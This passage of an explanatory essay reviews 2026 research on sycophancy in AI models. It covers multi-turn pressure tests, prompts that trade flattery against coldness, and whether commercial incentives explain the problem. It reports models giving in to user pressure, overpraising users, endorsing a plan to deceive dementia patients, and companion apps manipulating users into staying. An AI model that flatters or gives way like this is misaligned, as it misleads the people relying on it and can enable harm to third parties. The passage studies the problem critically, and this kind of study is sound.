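Simple tests can make sycophancy look nearly solved even when a model still shows it on harder ones. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about improving models' ethical reasoning, tested three recent small and mid-sized models with short questions designed to tempt them into agreement. It reports no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and reasoning method. On a harder test based on the Reddit posts, one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the poster's framing in five of ten cases.

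Longer conversations reveal more than short ones. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight recent models over five messages. In one conversation, a user worried about a performance review wanted help to justify manipulating test data. They used another model to assess whether the assistant had given in, overpraised the user or buried an important objection.

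Failure rates on the 390 conversations designed to test sycophancy ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was giving in to pressure. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, which helps explain why single-question tests detect so little sycophancy.

These rates probably overstate how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed. About two-thirds of the failures were mild enough to fix by changing or removing one clause.

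A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but often made them cold. The researchers used a separate set of 110 conversations to measure coldness, which included ignoring or misrepresenting what users had said about their feelings. They then wrote a prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth.

| | Ordinary prompt | Balanced prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
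| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 24.9% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | under 2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold | 0.9% | under 1% | 15.5% |

The balanced prompt may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers adjusted it to do well on their own test. Still, the results suggest companies could cut sycophancy substantially without retraining their models. Pulipaka and colleagues say no one has yet established a lasting fix in training.

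The pressure can also come from someone with a professional reason to ask. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about an intervention in dementia care that could involve deceiving patients, and scored their answers from 0 to 7. As the questions put more social pressure on them to approve, average scores fell from 7.0 to 4.0 for GPT-5, from 5.2 to 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 5.4 to 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6.0 to 0.2 for Mistral Large. By then, Mistral Large was helping to carry out the plan with almost no warnings.

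Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 models to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared models from many developers and found no significant trend since 2024.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a launch even when user tests looked good, and let some volunteers try new versions earlier. These changes address the failures in its April review more directly than its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people came back, it could still reward flattery, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot. OpenAI's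 later pledge not to optimise for time spent would not prevent this.

### How much commercial pressure explains

Advertising did not cause the GPT-4o episode, which happened nine months before OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT. Sycophancy was also present before the update, in a November 2024 version of GPT-4o that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested (2025, preprint). Anyone can download seven of the 11 models they tested, and a developer earns nothing directly when someone runs such a model on their own computer.

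Rates of sycophancy in current models do not split neatly by business model either. In the *FIGS* test, GPT-6 Astra had one of the three lowest rates, although OpenAI sells advertising. Every model failed at least 26% of the time, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose developer, Anthropic, has promised to keep advertising out of its assistant. However, the test used the researchers' own system prompts, so the results may not match what people see in ChatGPT or Claude.

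Ordinary training data can produce sycophancy without any commercial motive. People tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so a university that trained a model on volunteers' preferences could end up with a sycophantic model. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which sycophancy appeared even after the training data was carefully filtered. Williams and colleagues say researchers do not know how much sycophancy comes from the text models first learn from and how much comes from later training.

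Commercial pressure probably matters more in the choice of what to reward. Companies have reason to train on user approval despite its flaws, because users give ratings for free while paid raters are expensive, and a model that pleases its users is likely to keep more of them. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies also have little reason to remove sycophancy afterwards, because it encourages people to use their products.

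The GPT-4o episode supports only part of that argument. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, but withdrew it within days, even though keeping it might have increased use. Obvious flattery can embarrass a company and drive users away, and a companion app's manipulative goodbyes may do the same. Companies have less reason to correct flattery that users do not notice. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the agreeable chatbot objective or fair, so user complaints may not reveal subtle flattery.

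Flourish, the only companion app with nothing to sell, was also the only one that never manipulated users. This is the best evidence that business models matter, but Flourish was a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, and its purpose may explain its behaviour better than its lack of revenue. Among the other five apps, Chai carried advertisements but manipulated users less often than Replika and Character.ai, which had none.

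Stronger evidence would come from companies' launch decisions. If a company repeatedly chose a version of a model that was better at bringing people back over a more honest one, commercial pressure would be the likely reason. OpenAI's account of April 2025 comes close to such evidence. The company put users' reactions ahead of its experts' doubts, but the account does not mention revenue as a consideration.

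Flattering users also differs from favouring a sponsor, because flattery can succeed without anyone buying anything. Flattery and sponsorship could still reinforce each other. People in the live experiment trusted the agreeable chatbot 8% to 9% more than the critical one, and they might also trust its buying advice more, though none of these experiments tested that.
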